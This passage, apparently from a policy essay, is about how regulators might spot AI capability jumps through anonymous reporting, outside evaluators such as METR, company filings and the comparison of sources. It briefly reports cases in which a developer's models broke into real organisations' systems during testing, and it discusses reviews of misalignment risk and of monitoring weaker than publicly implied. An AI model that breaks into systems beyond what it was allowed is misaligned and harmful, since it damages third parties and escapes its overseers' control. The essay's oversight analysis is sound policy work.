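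People who file a report write their name and phone number on a strip attached to the form, so NASA's analysts can call them with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it, keeping no copy. The analysts remove details that could identify the airline or the people involved before adding a report to the public database. If a hazard is urgent, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, again without names.

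The stamped strip helps the pilot if the FAA finds out about the mistake some other way. The FAA can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed within ten days, didn't break the rule deliberately and had no other violation in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. Pilots therefore have a reason to report even if they doubt that anyone will act on their report.

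NASA has recently received about 100,000 reports a year, but it can't use them to measure how often a problem occurs. If reports of a certain error rise from 50 to 100 in a year, the error may have become twice as common. Or it may have happened 1,000 times in both years, with the share of crews reporting it rising from 5% to 10% after an accident made the news. NASA knows only that the error happened at least 100 times in the second year. This matters less to a regulator looking for capability jumps, because one true report of a dangerous model is enough to alert it. But the regulator couldn't conclude from a year without reports that no jumps had occurred.

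An AI version would need a recipient that can judge technical claims and has no power to fine developers or write rules. A US national laboratory might suit, since many of its staff already have security clearances. The laboratory could remove the employee's name but, unlike NASA, it would have to keep the company's, because defenders need to know which model to prepare for. That makes the employee harder to protect. If only 20 people have seen a test result, their managers may be able to guess who reported it.

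### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An employee usually sees only part of a company, while an outside evaluator can ask for the evidence behind the company's whole argument. The most detailed public examples of outside evaluation are METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic.

Anthropic's February risk report said there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, and based its agreement partly on evidence that had appeared since. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in its survey of only 16 staff, where each answer was 6% of the sample.

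The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the report's claim of a low risk of catastrophic harm from models pursuing goals their developer didn't intend. They worked only from the internal version. Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication, but did neither.

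Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied, so a regulator with only that version would have been too reassured. The review also gives regulators a reason to watch for capability jumps, because a large enough jump would remove the main basis for thinking the risk was low.

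### METR's assessment of research acceleration

METR had much more access for its assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on computing, staffing and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR wasn't paid, but it used Anthropic's models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR still didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

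METR estimated that progress had been roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which METR calculated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, perhaps because Anthropic had understated its earlier scores or because rivals tuned their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

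Adding the recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace.

Anthropic had described the acceleration more cautiously in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. The table adds METR's findings and Anthropic's later statement to investors.

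| Date | Source | Account of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of that report | Central estimate just below 2, more likely too high than too low, though the total might plausibly exceed 2 |
| 5 November | METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| 5 November | METR's own assessment | About 2, but possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |
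| 10 November | Anthropic's amended S-1, a filing for a planned share sale | Company has met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress |

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to measure with data like these. The more serious disagreement is about how certain the company was. It publicly suggested that the speed-up was clearly below two, but allowed in its private report that it might not be. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed their early warning threshold. METR published the review 113 days after that date, about as long as time horizons now take to double.

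Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. Readers can't assume the redacted evidence is worse than the published evidence, because Anthropic has a good commercial reason to withhold it either way.

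Gathering records for an outside evaluator can also uncover problems before the evaluator reads them. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth case in it, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

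### Why an evaluator may be unable to warn anyone

METR partners with AISI, gives technical help to the European AI Office and belongs to California's Cybersecurity Task Force. But it may know about a dangerous model and be unable to tell any of these bodies. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies would be unlikely to give METR access without rules like these.

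A contract could include an exception giving the evaluator the right to warn a named agency if, for example, a model beat the last one reported by an agreed margin in hacking, biology or AI research. The evaluator would tell the company at the same time but wouldn't need its approval. The agency would get the model's name, the scores and the evaluator's level of confidence, but no details of how the company trained the model.

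A company might refuse to sign, so a law would be more reliable. After the bank BCCI collapsed in 1991, the British Parliament required bank auditors to report certain serious concerns to the regulator, and auditors who do so in good faith don't breach their duty of confidentiality. An AI law could impose the same duty on evaluators and cancel any contract term that conflicts with it. SB 53 already restricts such terms for covered employees, but it doesn't appear to protect an outside evaluator's staff.

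A duty to warn could make companies less willing to let evaluators in. If evaluators had to report every concern, they might soon lose the access they need to find problems. The duty should therefore cover only a short list of serious findings, and the law should require large developers to accept evaluators. Illinois's yearly audits, which start in 2028, are a possible starting point.

Evaluators also need claims they can test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make the structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify or refute. An evaluator can test a claim that monitoring catches 90% of a specified kind of attack, but would struggle to test "our monitoring is effective". Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

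### Filings, chip orders and published figures

A regulator can also look for clues in documents that companies produce for other purposes. A registration statement such as an S-1 is more credible than a press release, because investors who buy the shares can sue over a material misstatement, even an honest one. Anthropic said in its amended S-1 that it had met its acceleration threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones. A regulator should ask which future models the company meant and what it expected them to do.

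Filings have other weaknesses as a source of early warnings. Companies write them for investors, who care more about revenue than about risks to water systems, and lawyers list so many risks that a new one may mean little. However, a company can give the SEC a confidential draft before publishing the filing, so the SEC may read a useful disclosure weeks before the public does. The AI regulator could ask to see the draft.

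Orders for cloud computing can show a company's plans months ahead, but not whether the chips are for training models or serving customers. Revenue helps distinguish these uses. If a company doubles its orders while its revenue is flat, the extra chips are more likely to be for research, and the regulator can ask about its next training run.

Companies' figures on their own productivity are harder to interpret. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Kwa, a METR researcher, argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, this means AI coding agents have more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher gets done, though others at METR disagree.

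An increase in code doesn't mean an equal increase in research. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each piece of code still needed the same amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could only produce twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that staff are also working differently, for example by writing code to test ideas they would once have dropped, most of which may fail.

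### Comparing the sources

The regulator should first identify which model and skill each source is describing, the date, and the size of the change. Many apparent disagreements then disappear. For example, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code doesn't contradict METR's doubling of progress, because code and progress are different quantities.

The next step is to trace each claim to the person or data it came from. METR's assessment, Lorica, Bot Mutiny, Brinsa and Mowshowitz all relied mainly on what METR had learned from Anthropic, so an official reading them in November 2026 could have mistaken them for five independent sources that agreed. Anthropic's S-1 came five days after METR's assessment, so the company's lawyers may have taken the assessment into account too. METR's analysis was independent and could catch a mistake in Anthropic's reasoning, but a mistake in the scores Anthropic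 supplied would have been much harder for METR to catch.

Counting one source several times can badly distort a regulator's judgment. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a company has had a capability jump, then hears three reports of one. Each report is four times as likely if the jump is real as if it isn't. If the reports are independent, they multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and the probability rises to 77%. If all three come from the same engineer, they multiply the odds by only 4, and the probability rises to 17%. A simple safeguard is to give every original source, even an anonymous one, a code number and count each number once.

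Some disagreements should still prompt an inquiry, even though most will have an innocent explanation.

| Disagreement | Possible innocent explanation | What to ask for first |
|---|---|---|
| An employee describes a dangerous skill that the company hasn't reported | The employee saw one lucky attempt | Test logs for that skill |
| The company's private account is more worrying than its public one | It was protecting trade secrets | Both versions, with the differences marked |
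| The company and an evaluator disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold | They used different data or definitions | Both calculations |
| The company suddenly restricts its best model but reports no jump | A security problem | The date of the decision and the reason for it |
| A filing mentions an ability missing from the company's report to the regulator | Lawyers were listing every conceivable risk | The evidence behind the statement |

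The regulator shouldn't wait for a second source if the first has direct knowledge of a dangerous skill. One credible report that a model can break into hospital computers justifies asking for the logs within 72 hours. A general claim that research is speeding up can wait until a source with different data supports it.

An inquiry can expose the employee who prompted it. If a regulator suddenly asks one company about one test, managers will wonder who talked. The regulator can instead ask every large developer the same question and include it among several others. It should also send similar sets of questions at irregular intervals when it has received no report, so that a company can't tell whether an employee's warning prompted any of them.
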